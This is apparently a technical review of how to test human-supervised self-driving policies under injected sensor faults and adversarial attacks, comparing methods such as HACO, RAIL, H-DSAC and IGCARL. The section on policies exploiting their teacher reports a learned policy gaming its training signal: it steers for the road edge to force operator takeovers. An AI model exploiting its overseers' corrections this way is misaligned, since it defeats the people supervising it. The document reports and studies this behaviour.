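# Testing self-driving policies that rely on a human operator under injected sensor faults and cyberattacks

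## What the test has to find out

A self-driving policy is a learned function that turns what a car observes into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can train one by trial and error in a simulator, from recordings of human driving, or with a human operator who watches the car while it learns and takes over when the policy errs. A takeover, which some papers call an "intervention" or "disengagement", occurs when the operator's commands replace the policy's. An operator may also supervise a finished policy, either from the driver's seat or remotely.

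Much of the testing happens in simulation, and the more demanding tests deliberately corrupt one of the car's signals. This corruption, called a disturbance, can imitate a fault, such as a steering motor that accidentally pulls to one side, or an attack, in which an adversary chooses the corruption to cause harm. A test run without a disturbance is a clean run. The results are hard to interpret because they depend on a chain of parts, one of which may be a human operator, and a single score rarely shows which part was responsible for it.

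### The control loop

*Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIL, a system that drives a simulated car through roundabouts and traffic in MetaDrive, a lightweight simulator that generates its own maps. Ten times a second, the policy receives an observation made up of 72 range readings, the car's own motion and some information about the lane. The readings reach out to 60 metres and come from a LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The policy then outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering, up to 0.35 radians (about 20 degrees) to either side. The other sets the acceleration, from braking at 4 metres per second squared to speeding up at 2.5.

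In the simplest design this command goes straight to the actuators, which turn the wheels and work the brakes. RAIL passes it through a shield first, a runtime layer that alters or replaces commands that look unsafe. Software computes a risk score between 0 and 1 from three cues: the mismatch between the planned curve and the curve the car actually drives, the time left before a collision, and how unusual the LiDAR readings are compared with clean data. Below a threshold of 0.3 the policy's command goes through unchanged. Above it, the car executes

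u = (1 − α)a + αã

where a is the policy's command, ã is the shield's safer version, and α lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the risk. If the policy's command is to speed up at 1 metre per second squared, the shield's is to brake at 3, and α is 0.5, the car brakes at 1.

The operator can override the outcome at any moment, and the car then follows the operator's command instead of a blended one. The actuators respond, the car and the simulated traffic around it move, and the sensors produce the next observation.

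A disturbance can enter this loop at several points, and where it enters changes what the test measures. In one test, Wasif and colleagues added a phantom obstacle to the LiDAR readings, which corrupts everything downstream of the sensor. In another, they added a false offset to the command between the policy and the shield. The shield then had a chance to correct the offset immediately, but the policy could respond only after the car had begun to drift.

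### Reward, cost, episode and closed loop

A reward is a number that the simulator gives at each step to score how well the car drives by the designers' standards. The formula in *From Learning to Mastery* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is typical. The car gains reward for the distance it has covered since the last step and for its speed as a fraction of the maximum allowed. It loses reward for a collision or for leaving the road, and it gains 10 on arrival. The return is the total reward over a whole drive. Safety cost is a separate count, which here goes up by one for each collision with a vehicle or obstacle.

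The test should count crashes separately from the return, or total reward, because rewards for progress can offset penalties for crashes. In simulations by Li and colleagues, a standard trial-and-error method called SAC and their own human-taught method, H-DSAC, had similar returns of 350 and 353. But the SAC policy averaged 1.00 collisions per drive, while the H-DSAC policy averaged 0.31.

One such drive is called an episode. It ends when the car arrives, crashes, leaves the road or runs out of time, which in the RAIL tests happens after 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The success rate is the share of episodes in which the car reaches the destination under the test's rules. These rules vary. Wasif and colleagues don't count an episode as a success if the car collides or leaves the road, while Li and colleagues require only that it arrive. Some experiments aren't divided into episodes. When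 the H-DSAC team tested a real vehicle on campus roads, they let it drive for 100,000 steps under supervision without dividing the time into separate drives, so they could report a falling takeover rate and some completed routes, but no success rate.

All of these measures make most sense in a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what it observes next. An open-loop test instead replays recorded driving and scores the policy's output against the recording. Open-loop tests are cheap and easy to repeat, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that they score the policy only in situations that the expert driver got into. The policy's commands don't affect where the car goes in the replay, so, as *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, the test cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the car recovers.

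*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for seven driving methods and found no significant correlation between open-loop path error and closed-loop driving score. The method with the smallest path error had the second-worst closed-loop score. The sample was small, and a newer open-loop score built around safety rules did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 in a sample of eight. But even with that score, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Disturbance tests mostly measure recovery, so running them in open loop seems hard to justify.

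### What the human is there for

A human operator can teach a driving policy during training. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) trained a policy in simulation with HACO, a method that learns from an operator's takeovers. The operator kept their hands on a steering wheel and, when danger approached, pressed a paddle and drove the car to safety. The operator drove for 8,316 of the 30,000 training steps, a little over a quarter, and the whole session took about 50 minutes. The trained policy then drove without an operator on new maps, with a success rate of 0.83. Operators had usually avoided danger by slowing down, and the policy likewise drove slowly and yielded often.

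A safety driver has another job, which is to prevent harm while an unfinished system drives on a public road. Draft rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2026) define a test driver as a person in the driver's seat. SAE International's *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles* also covers only drivers inside the vehicle, because "too little is published or known" about testing with remote drivers.

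In service, the human becomes a supervisor, and the terms for this role describe different powers. FAME's European glossary entry *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025) describes a person who must be ready to drive when the system issues a request or visibly fails. A remote driver, as defined in FAME's *Remote driving* (2025), steers and brakes in real time and has the authority to overrule the system. A remote assistant usually does neither. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), an investigation by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, questioned seven American companies and found that their remote staff generally give the car guidance or approvals and leave the driving to it, although Tesla's may drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. Average one-way delays ranged from about 100 to 300 milliseconds. A person steering a simulator with no delay therefore poorly represents someone who sends advice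 over such a link.

A policy that had a teacher may therefore be tested alone, with a safety driver, or with a remote supervisor. These are different systems, and testers have to state which one produced each result. In the HACO experiments, Li and colleagues removed the part of the training objective that penalised takeovers. The resulting policy steered straight for the edge of the road, because doing so forced the operator to take over, and the training method gave high value to what the operator then did. Such a car might look tolerable with an attentive human aboard, but its success rate when driving alone was 0.00. They ran this variant only once, but a fall from 0.83 to zero is hard to attribute to chance.

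### Why a good clean score does not settle the matter

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL and three baseline policies in clean runs and under both of their attacks. Of the baselines, PPO learns by trial and error from reward, and HACO and HAIM learn with a human who takes over. The takeover columns give the share of attacked episodes in which the operator took over at least once.

| Policy | Success, clean | Success, false commands | Takeover, false commands | Success, phantom obstacle | Takeover, phantom obstacle |
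|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| HACO | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| HAIM | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| RAIL | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.03 |

The methods rank in nearly the same order in every column, so the clean score gives some indication of which will do better under attack, but it doesn't predict how much each will lose. PPO, with a clean score of 0.67, lost about two thirds of its successes when the commands were false and about a quarter when the obstacle was false. HAIM and RAIL tie in clean runs and differ by six points under false commands, but that gap could be noise, since the paper gives no spread for the attacked runs and the clean scores vary by several points between repetitions.

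The takeover columns separate the two systems much more clearly. HAIM needed the operator in 74% of the episodes with false commands, and RAIL in 37%. HACO's success rate of 0.58 came with a takeover in nine out of ten episodes, so it measures the policy and the operator together and doesn't show how the policy would have done alone. Under false commands, HACO also has an attack success rate, the share of attacked episodes that end in a crash or off the road, of 0.75. No episode can count towards both rates, yet they add up to 1.33, so they cannot describe the same set of episodes.

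### Whose crash rate is it?

The operator's contribution is easiest to see on real roads, where the operator's job is to prevent crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, plus 65,000 miles with nobody there. The cars had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, one of them involving a driverless car. For each time an operator switched off the automated driving, the researchers simulated the next few seconds as if the operator had done nothing. These simulations produced 29 further contacts.

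The cars and their operators together had 17 contacts, and Waymo estimates that the cars alone would have had about 46. The estimate depends on a model of how other drivers would have braked or swerved, and Schwall and colleagues call such simulations informative but not definitive. The record is also old, and the software has long since changed. But the method carries over well to a simulator, where a tester can rerun the same seconds without the operator's commands.

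Without such a rerun, the crash count could overstate or understate the software's share of the fault. Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* describes nine crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, in cars that each carried a safety monitor. The reports are heavily redacted, so it is difficult to tell how much of the fault lay with the software and how much with the timing of the safety monitor's response.

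Training records need the same care. HACO's training produced about 30 safety violations and SAC's about 2,760, a difference that Li and colleagues attribute to the operator's protection. Much of the difference arises because SAC trained for a million steps and HACO for only 30,000. Per step, SAC had about three times as many violations. The operator did reduce violations during training, but once the operator had left, HACO's policy did not commit fewer violations than SAC's, averaging 0.79 per test episode against 0.73.

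Counting takeovers is not enough, because most of them don't prevent a collision. In the Waymo simulations, more than 99.9% of disengagements would have led to no contact even without the takeover. The California DMV cites over-reporting of routine deactivations as a reason to replace its disengagement reports with reports on safety-relevant situations.

### The questions

The test has to find out whether the car stays safe. This requires counting collisions and road departures during and after the disturbance, and recording who or what was in control when each one happened.

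The test has to find out whether the car still reaches its destination, because a car can avoid most collisions by barely moving. In the H-DSAC comparison, a policy trained to copy recorded human commands collided 0.12 times per episode, less often than the human demonstrator at 0.39, but never reached its destination. The cost in that test counted only collisions, so a car that promptly left the road would have scored well on it.

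The test has to measure how often the operator takes over, for how long, whether the takeover prevented a crash, and how much effort supervision takes. Figures from outside the laboratory are scarce. All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in.

The test should compare the policy under disturbance with three baselines. A clean run of the same policy shows the effect of the disturbance, and a run without the operator shows the effect of the operator. Runs of other policies under the same disturbance show whether the method was worth the effort. Wasif and colleagues compared RAIL with twelve other methods in clean runs, but with only three of them under attack. Those three did not include SAC, whose clean success rate of 0.83 equalled HACO's.

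## Choosing the policies to compare

A disturbance can put the car into situations that a policy may not have practised, and which situations it has practised depends on what it learned from. The most useful baselines are therefore policies that learned in different ways. For example, a policy trained by trial and error has crashed thousands of times in simulation and been in many bad positions, whereas a policy trained on an hour of careful human driving has been in hardly any.

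The attacks by Wasif and colleagues and the two adversarial-attack studies described below cover only some of the policy families. The weaknesses given here for the other families are predictions based on how those policies learn.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning lets a policy drive in a simulator and adjusts it to increase the expected return,

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over many drives, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for slightly less. With reward shaping, the reward includes a penalty for each crash.

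PPO (proximal policy optimization) learns only from its latest driving. For each action it estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than the average from that position. It then makes good actions more likely, in small steps. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c)·A )

where the clip function holds ρ within c of 1. With c = 0.2, an action with an advantage of 2 can contribute at most 2.4, which it does once it is 1.2 times as likely as before. Making it likelier still gains nothing, and this keeps one lucky drive from overturning the policy.

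SAC (soft actor-critic) stores its past driving and reuses it. It learns a value function Q(s, a), an estimate of the return from taking action a in state s, by shrinking the gap between Q(s, a) and the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. It also adds a bonus for variety:

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( rₜ + βH(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices. β sets the size of the bonus, which keeps the policy trying alternatives.

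PPO and SAC need a reward function, a simulator and a lot of driving, but no human. They encounter many bad positions in training, but always with accurate sensors, so training doesn't teach the policy to give nearly identical commands for nearly identical readings. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* by making small, carefully computed changes to the observations. PPO and SAC completed every episode without the attack, but under its strongest setting their success rates were 1% and 6.5%, respectively.

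### Learning under a limit on crashes

Safe reinforcement learning keeps the cost of crashes apart from the reward. The policy has to maximise its return while its expected cost C(π) stays at or below a limit d. The usual way to do this is with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price on crashes:

min over λ ≥ 0, max over π:  J(π) − λ( C(π) − d )

Training alternates between improving the policy with the penalty weight λ held fixed and adjusting λ. The weight rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls, possibly to zero, when the policy stays under it. SAC-Lag and PPO-Lag are SAC and PPO with this addition. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) instead enforces the limit within each update. It searches close to the current policy for one that has a higher return and is predicted to stay within the limit.

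These methods need the same data as ordinary reinforcement learning, plus a cost signal and a limit d. In the HACO experiments, Li and colleagues set the limit at 1, and each collision added 1 to the cost. If the limit applied to a whole episode, it allowed one collision per drive. SAC with a shaped reward averaged 0.73 safety violations per test episode, which was already below that, and SAC-Lag averaged 0.72. The multiplier made a larger difference in PPO, where it reduced violations from 3.41 to 1.18 but also lowered the success rate from 0.69 to 0.51. To measure the effect of a safety constraint, a tester should set a limit that the unconstrained policy clearly breaks.

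Even a tight limit only bounds the average cost over drives like those in training. It does not bound the cost of drives in which the LiDAR readings are wrong, and testing under a disturbance should expose this.

### Learning from recordings

Behaviour cloning treats driving as copying. Given a set D of recorded states and human actions, it minimises

−E[ log π(a|s) ], averaged over the pairs (s, a) in D

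so that the human's action becomes the most probable one in each recorded state. It needs no simulator, reward or further human effort. But a small error takes the car to a position slightly unlike any in the recording, where the next error is likely to be larger. A disturbance starts this process at once.

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a policy to match the human's behaviour over whole drives. A classifier learns to tell the human's state-action pairs from the policy's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier classifies as human. The policy must drive in the simulator to learn this, and it crashes during training. It practises from more positions than a behaviour-cloning policy does, but it gets no direct penalty for crashing, so it may have little to guide it back when the car is knocked off course.

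CQL (conservative Q-learning) is an offline method. It learns a value function as SAC does, but from a fixed dataset of states, actions and rewards. The danger is that Q overrates actions that nobody tried, since no data can correct it. CQL therefore adds a penalty to the usual error,

w( E[Q(s, a) for a from the policy] − E[Q(s, a) for a from the data] )

where w is a weight. This pushes down the value of the policy's own ideas and pushes up the value of recorded actions. The car should then stay close to what the data cover, which helps little once a false steering command has pushed it somewhere else.

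These predictions are hard to test because the policies in the published comparisons rarely reach their destination. Li and colleagues trained all three methods on about an hour of human driving, or 36,000 steps, in which the driver reached the destination in 98% of episodes. The clean success rates were 0.01 for behaviour cloning, 0.13 for GAIL and 0.11 for CQL. Two later teams recorded about 50,000 steps each and got similar results, with CQL at 0.09 and 0.13.

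If a baseline already fails in clean runs, testers cannot measure how much an attack degrades it. To learn about this family of policies, they probably need recordings that include mistakes and recoveries, and they should confirm that the policy can drive before they inject faults or attacks.

### Learning from corrections

HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression (IWR) add the missing recoveries to the training data. Both begin with behaviour cloning. The policy then drives while an operator watches and takes over when necessary, and the operator's commands are added to the dataset for another round of cloning. In the HACO comparison, the first round used 30,000 recorded steps, because 10,000 or 20,000 had not been enough to teach basic driving. Four operator-supervised rounds of 5,000 steps each followed.

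HG-DAgger weights every step equally, so a few seconds of human takeover have little effect on training when the data also contains thousands of steps of ordinary driving. IWR gives the takeovers extra weight. In Li and colleagues' single run of each method, HG-DAgger reached a success rate of 0.04 and IWR reached 0.64.

Both methods need an operator throughout the supervised period, and they learn the recoveries that the operator happened to demonstrate. A disturbance should therefore do the most harm when it creates an emergency that never came up in training. IWR drives well enough without disturbances for a test to show this effect, but behaviour cloning does not.

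### HACO, step by step

HACO also learns from takeovers, but it uses them to learn a value function instead of copying them. It never receives a reward from the simulator.

At each step the policy proposes an action aₙ, and the operator either lets it through or takes over with an action aₕ. The car executes

â = I·aₕ + (1 − I)·aₙ

where I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The memory stores both actions, so each step of a takeover records what the policy would have done and what the operator did instead.

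From these pairs HACO learns a proxy value, which stands in for the return. Training minimises

E[ I·( Q(s, aₙ) − Q(s, aₕ) ) ]

which lowers the value of the rejected action and raises the value of the human one. Steps without a takeover contribute nothing here.

Takeovers happen mostly in dangerous moments, and the policy also has to know which earlier actions lead towards them. HACO therefore borrows the update from SAC and leaves out the reward. It moves Q(s, â) towards the target

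y = γE[ Q(s′, a′) − β log π(a′|s′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy would choose there. Value spreads backwards in this way from the takeovers to the driving that came before them. The term with the logarithm is the entropy bonus, which encourages the policy to explore whatever the operator permits.

The last component is a charge for causing a takeover. Its size depends on the angle between the two actions, treated as arrows with a steering part and an acceleration part:

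C = 1 − (aₙ·aₕ) / (|aₙ||aₕ|)

If the policy wants (0.1, 0.8), a slight turn with strong acceleration, and the operator chooses (0.1, −0.8), the charge is 1.97, close to the maximum of 2. If the policy is already braking gently and the operator brakes hard in the same direction, the charge is zero. HACO applies the charge only at the first step of a takeover. A second value function, Qⁱⁿᵗ, estimates the total of all such charges still to come, and the policy maximises

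E[ Q(s, a) − β log π(a|s) − Qⁱⁿᵗ(s, a) ]

Li and colleagues also derive a bound on the danger during training. If the operator acts unsafely with probability at most h per step, and misses an unsafe action with probability at most m, then the discounted sum of failure probabilities is at most

( h + m + γh²K/(1 − γ) ) / (1 − γ)

where K measures how much freedom the operator allows. With γ = 0.99, an operator who errs once in 1,000 steps and misses once in 1,000 contributes about 0.2 through the first two terms. The proof assumes that the policy's probability density never exceeds 1, which fails once a policy concentrates on a narrow range of commands, so the formula is better read as a guide than as a guarantee. It does show what the protection depends on. A disturbance that also corrupts the operator's view would raise both h and m. The bound doesn't apply at all once the operator has left.

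### The 2022 comparison

Li and colleagues trained HACO and its baselines on 50 MetaDrive scenes and tested them, without an operator, on 50 others. The scenes contained moving traffic, traffic cones and warning triangles. They trained each baseline that needed no live operator five times with different seeds, HACO three times, and HG-DAgger and IWR only once each because human time was scarce. One person took part in each experiment.

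| Method | Steps of data | Violations in training | Violations per test episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, shaped reward | 1,000,000 | 2,760 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| PPO, shaped reward | 1,000,000 | 24,340 | 3.41 | 0.69 |
| SAC-Lag | 1,000,000 | 1,840 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| PPO-Lag | 1,000,000 | 11,640 | 1.18 | 0.51 |
| CPO | 1,000,000 | 4,360 | 1.71 | 0.21 |
| CQL | 36,000 | none | 6.82 | 0.11 |
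| Behaviour cloning | 36,000 | none | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| GAIL | 36,000 plus simulator driving | 3,700 | 4.42 | 0.13 |
| HG-DAgger | 50,000 | 38 | 2.38 | 0.04 |
| IWR | 50,000 | 77 | 3.39 | 0.64 |
| HACO | 30,000 | 30 | 0.79 | 0.83 |

HACO matched SAC with about a thirtieth of the driving. Their success rates differ by one point, which doesn't make HACO clearly better because SAC's rate varied by 18 points between seeds. HACO's varied by only 4, which may matter to someone who can train a policy only once or twice.

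The method also worked in CARLA, a simulator with more realistic graphics, where the policy's input was a top-down map of the scene. HACO trained on 8,000 steps in one virtual town and reached a success rate of 0.35 in another. PPO needed 500,000 steps to reach the same rate, and it had 81 safety violations on average, compared with 12 for HACO. A success rate this low makes it hard to measure the effect of a disturbance on either policy.

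### When the policy exploits its teacher

The variant without the takeover charge steered for the edge of the road because HACO's value function describes the policy and the operator together.

Li and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, a fixed 1 for each takeover. The trained car never left its starting point. They explain that operators react late, so the policy may already have begun to correct itself when the operator takes over, and a fixed penalty then punishes the correction. The angle-based penalty is small in that case because the operator's and the policy's actions agree. The motionless car had 0.42 violations per episode, fewer than HACO's 0.79.

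In another variant, the operator took over rarely but drove for long stretches, and the success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.40. The operator's habits are therefore part of the training method, and testers who retrain HACO should record them. Li and colleagues ran these variants only once or a few times, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain, but the variant in which the car didn't move clearly failed.

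### What HAIM-DRL adds

HAIM-DRL, which appears as HAIM in the RAIL comparison, keeps HACO's machinery and adds a charge for upsetting the traffic behind. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, call this a "disturbance cost", though it has nothing to do with corrupted signals. When the car's acceleration crosses a threshold, the software predicts how the following vehicles will respond, using a standard car-following formula called the Intelligent Driver Model. The charge depends on the difference between their predicted average speed v′ and their current average speed v:

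C = 1 − exp( −(v′ − v) )

A third value function adds up the expected future charges, and the policy subtracts it alongside the one for takeovers.

As printed, the penalty is 0.63 when the following vehicles are about to speed up by one metre per second, and −1.72 when they are about to slow down by the same amount. This rewards the car for holding up traffic, the opposite of the stated aim. Huang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone rebuilding the method can check which sign was used to train the policy.

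In clean MetaDrive tests, HAIM-DRL had a success rate of 0.85, against 0.83 for HACO, and 0.76 violations per episode, against 0.78. These differences are well within the variation between runs. The operator drove for 7,759 steps with HAIM-DRL and 8,369 with HACO. HAIM-DRL improved more on the rate of traffic disruption, but the size of the gain is unclear because its rate is 0.0023 in the main results and 0.023 in the ablations. The accompanying text and learning curves fit 0.023, which would be about 40% below HACO's 0.038.

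Some of the baseline figures don't seem to be new measurements. The results for CPO in MetaDrive and for PPO in CARLA match those in the 2022 HACO paper to the last digit. The success rate with infrequent takeovers is also 0.397 in both papers, although the methods and operators differ. The two papers therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence on these points.

HAIM-DRL has learned to brake gently for the sake of the cars behind, so it might brake too gently when a sensor fault delays its detection of an obstacle. Tests without faults or attacks can't show whether this happens. HAIM-DRL did slightly better than HACO in the attacks by Wasif and colleagues, so there is no sign of this problem yet, but neither of those attacks was designed to look for it.

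### H-DSAC and the move to a real car

Li and colleagues, a separate group at Tianjin University, developed H-DSAC, which changes how takeovers become values. HACO only ranks the human action above the rejected one, whereas H-DSAC gives them fixed targets of 1 and −1, following an earlier method called proxy value propagation (PVP). Like HACO, it spreads the values to other states without a reward. It has no separate penalty for takeovers, but the fixed target of −1 may serve the same purpose, since a policy can't easily raise its score through actions assigned a low value.

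The other change is that the value network outputs a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single number. This makes learning steadier, because uncertain estimates cause smaller corrections. However, the policy maximises the mean and ignores the standard deviation, so a disturbance that makes the outcome highly uncertain doesn't by itself make the car slow down.

In simulation, Li and colleagues trained on 20 scenes and tested on ten others. H-DSAC succeeded in 83% of episodes and PVP in 80%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. But PVP had 0.65 collisions per episode, about twice as many as H-DSAC. Part of H-DSAC's advantage probably comes from its new value network rather than the human, since the same network without human teaching had 0.47 collisions per episode, less than half of SAC's figure. The comparison left out HACO but included HG-DAgger, which succeeded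 in 30% of episodes, compared with 4% in the HACO experiments. A baseline's name alone is therefore a poor guide to how well a particular team's version drives.

The H-DSAC group then trained a policy from scratch on a real vehicle, with a driver who could take over using a button, the steering wheel or the pedals. For the first 10,000 steps the car behaved almost randomly and the driver took over constantly. By 40,000 steps it could drive straight, though its speed still oscillated. Takeovers rose again at about 50,000 steps, when the team introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles. By 80,000 steps the car completed the training route on its own. At ten steps a second, 100,000 steps take a little under three hours.

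The car later drove a second route, on which it passed an obstacle and a parked vehicle and got through a busy intersection. This shows that the approach is practical outside a simulator, though the team ran no other method on the vehicle for comparison. The car's software first detects objects in the LiDAR data and then converts them into 240 distances, the same form that the simulator supplies. A tester could therefore inject a false object before or after the detector, but only injecting it before would show whether the detector filters anything out.

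The success rate without corrupted signals stayed between 0.83 and 0.85 from HACO in 2022 to RAIL in 2026, though the test sets differed. The improvements over that period were fewer collisions, somewhat less human effort and the move to a real car. The papers that introduced HACO, HAIM-DRL and H-DSAC don't report tests with a corrupted signal. The evidence here on the robustness of HACO and HAIM-DRL therefore comes from the RAIL experiments, and there is no such evidence for H-DSAC.

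### Training against an attacker

If a human-taught policy holds up better than PPO under attack, the human's teaching may be the reason, or PPO may just be a weak baseline. The obvious policy to add to the comparison is one trained adversarially, which needs no operator and learns while an attacker corrupts its observations.

Fan and colleagues built such a method, called IGCARL, for an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in the traffic simulator SUMO. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. It observes the car's speed and heading and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. The attacker is itself a SAC policy, and it earns a reward only when the car crashes. Many earlier attackers aimed to reduce the driver's total reward, which they could do by making the car slow. At each step IGCARL's attacker picks an acceleration that it wants the car to choose. A search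 then looks for the change δ to the observation o that minimises

‖ a* − π(o + δ) ‖²

where a* is the wanted acceleration and no entry of δ exceeds a bound ε. The search uses the policy's own gradients, so this attacker has full access to the software it attacks.

The driving policy maximises its return under two constraints, again using Lagrange multipliers. Its actions on clean observations must be unlikely to lead to a crash, according to the attacker's value function, and its action on a corrupted observation must stay close to its action on the clean one. The second constraint directly addresses the weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning.

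An attack at every step is a severe assumption. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, used the same kind of left turn but let the attacker corrupt at most five of up to 30 steps, so the attacker also had to learn when to attack. Their method, CARRL, stores attacked and clean experience separately and draws half of each training batch from each store, because otherwise the few attacked steps would make up only a small share of the batch.

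The table gives success rates in percent, with ε = 0.05 in both attacks. FNI is another safe reinforcement learning method, and DARRL is an older adversarially trained one whose attacker plans only one step at a time.

| Policy | Clean, Fan and colleagues | Attack at every step | Clean, Wei and colleagues | Attack at up to five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 1.0 | 100 | 12.7 |
| SAC | 100 | 6.5 | 89.2 | 12.8 |
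| SAC-Lag | 100 | 4.8 | 96.3 | 48.2 |
| FNI | 100 | 7.0 | 100 | 23.3 |
| DARRL | 98.5 | 68.2 | 81.7 | 42.2 |
| IGCARL | 100 | 87.2 | not tested | not tested |
| CARRL | not tested | not tested | 100 | 95.6 |

The gap between IGCARL and ordinary reinforcement learning is about 80 points, far larger than any gap among HACO, HAIM-DRL and RAIL. A comparison under attack that leaves out policies like IGCARL can't show that a human teacher is the better way to make a policy robust.

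Whether safe reinforcement learning helps depends on the attack. SAC-Lag did no better than SAC when the attacker acted at every step, but succeeded almost four times as often as SAC when the attacker could act only five times. In the second case, it also beat DARRL, which had trained against continuous attack. These results come from two studies whose policies also performed differently without an attack, so the type of attack may not explain the whole difference. Still, a policy ranking from one kind of attack doesn't carry over to another.

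The winners' scores warrant some caution. The 27.9% gain over DARRL that Fan and colleagues report is relative, and the absolute difference is 19 percentage points. At the mildest setting, ε = 0.01, plain SAC succeeded in 99.2% of episodes and IGCARL in 96.0%, so adversarial training did not improve the success rate there. IGCARL also did worse at ε = 0.03, with 74.5%, than at 0.05. A larger bound allows every change that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack at 0.05 must be at least as strong as the best at 0.03. The search at 0.05 probably missed stronger attacks, in which case the true worst-case success rate is below 87%.

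CARRL scored 95.6% against the kind of attack it trained on. Wei and colleagues report that when it was attacked at every step, its success rate only equalled that of the best existing methods, though it crashed less often. With the five-step attack at ε = 0.07, its success rate dropped to 61.3%. CARRL also drives more slowly than PPO, averaging 11.0 metres per second in clean runs against PPO's 13.0, though both had a perfect success rate.

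Faults may call for a different baseline. Fan and colleagues also added random noise to the observations, which resembles sensor error more than an attack does, but they measured only how far the noise shifted the policy's commands, not how often the car crashed. They also found that a policy can look stable by a measure like this and still fail. The commands of TD3, another standard reinforcement learning method, shifted the least of the baselines under small one-step changes, yet TD3 completed only 5% of episodes when the attacker planned ahead.

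### Which policies to run

Neither left-turn study attacked a policy trained by CQL, behaviour cloning, GAIL, HG-DAgger, IWR or HACO. The RAIL experiments did not attack an offline or imitation policy either, and none of this work directly compares a human-taught policy with an adversarially trained one.

SAC with a shaped reward is the natural reference because it matches HACO in clean runs and learns without a human. SAC-Lag also belongs in the comparison, with a limit tight enough to change its behaviour. Among imitation methods, IWR is the best available choice because its success rates of 0.61 to 0.70 in clean runs are high enough to show a drop. Behaviour cloning and CQL can be added once someone has trained versions that reach the destination. HACO and H-DSAC would cover human teaching with and without a penalty for takeovers, respectively.

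The adversarially trained policy takes the most work to prepare. The published versions control only acceleration at one intersection and take a short list of nearby vehicles as input, so testers would have to retrain the policy in their own simulator to use LiDAR readings and to steer. They should also leave at least one type of disturbance out of its training, so that the policies can be compared on a disturbance none of them has trained on.

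It would also help to include a version of HACO trained with corrupted signals from the start, with the operator correcting the resulting mistakes. Comparing it with ordinary HACO would show the effect of earlier exposure to the disturbance, while comparing it with adversarially trained SAC would come closer to isolating the operator's contribution.

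## Choosing the simulator and the driving scenarios

The simulator must provide the kind of observation the policy was trained on. The RAIL experiments used MetaDrive, with a short list of LiDAR distances as the observation, so testers can repeat them there almost unchanged. A policy that drives from camera images needs CARLA or a similar simulator. If more than one simulator would work, the choice depends on which signals the test will corrupt and whether a person will be driving.

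### MetaDrive and CARLA

MetaDrive draws its scenes with Panda3D, a simple graphics engine. Its LiDAR measures distances to plain geometric shapes, so the readings lack the stray reflections and missed returns of a real sensor. *DriveE2E* (Yu, Yang et al., 2025) rates MetaDrive's fidelity as low and CARLA's as medium. However, the paper promotes its own CARLA benchmark and is concerned mostly with how scenes look, and appearance makes little difference to a policy that receives only 72 distances.

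CARLA is more useful when a test corrupts one of several sensors. Yu and colleagues equipped a simulated car with a 64-channel LiDAR, six cameras, five radars, and sensors for position and motion. A tester can blind one camera on such a car and see whether the policy relies on the other sensors. MetaDrive usually gives the policy only a list of distances, so the policy has no other sensor to rely on.

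Both simulators give the tester access to the sensor data and the driving commands. In MetaDrive, each control step is a single Python call that takes a command and returns an observation, so a few lines of code around the call can alter either one. CARLA also has a Python interface, and version 0.9.16 added a direct connection to ROS 2, a messaging system common in robotics. According to the developers' announcement, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release* (MattRoweEAIF, 2025), the connection carries both the sensor data and the control of the car. A small program can receive a message, change it and send it on without changes to the driving software.

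CARLA is the better choice for testing an existing driving system. Its documentation covers two that can drive in the simulator, the open-source Autoware and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super. TIER IV, which leads Autoware's development, contributed to the native Autoware support in CARLA 1.0 (TIER IV, 2026). MetaDrive is less useful for this, although researchers have used it to test the driver-assistance system OpenPilot.

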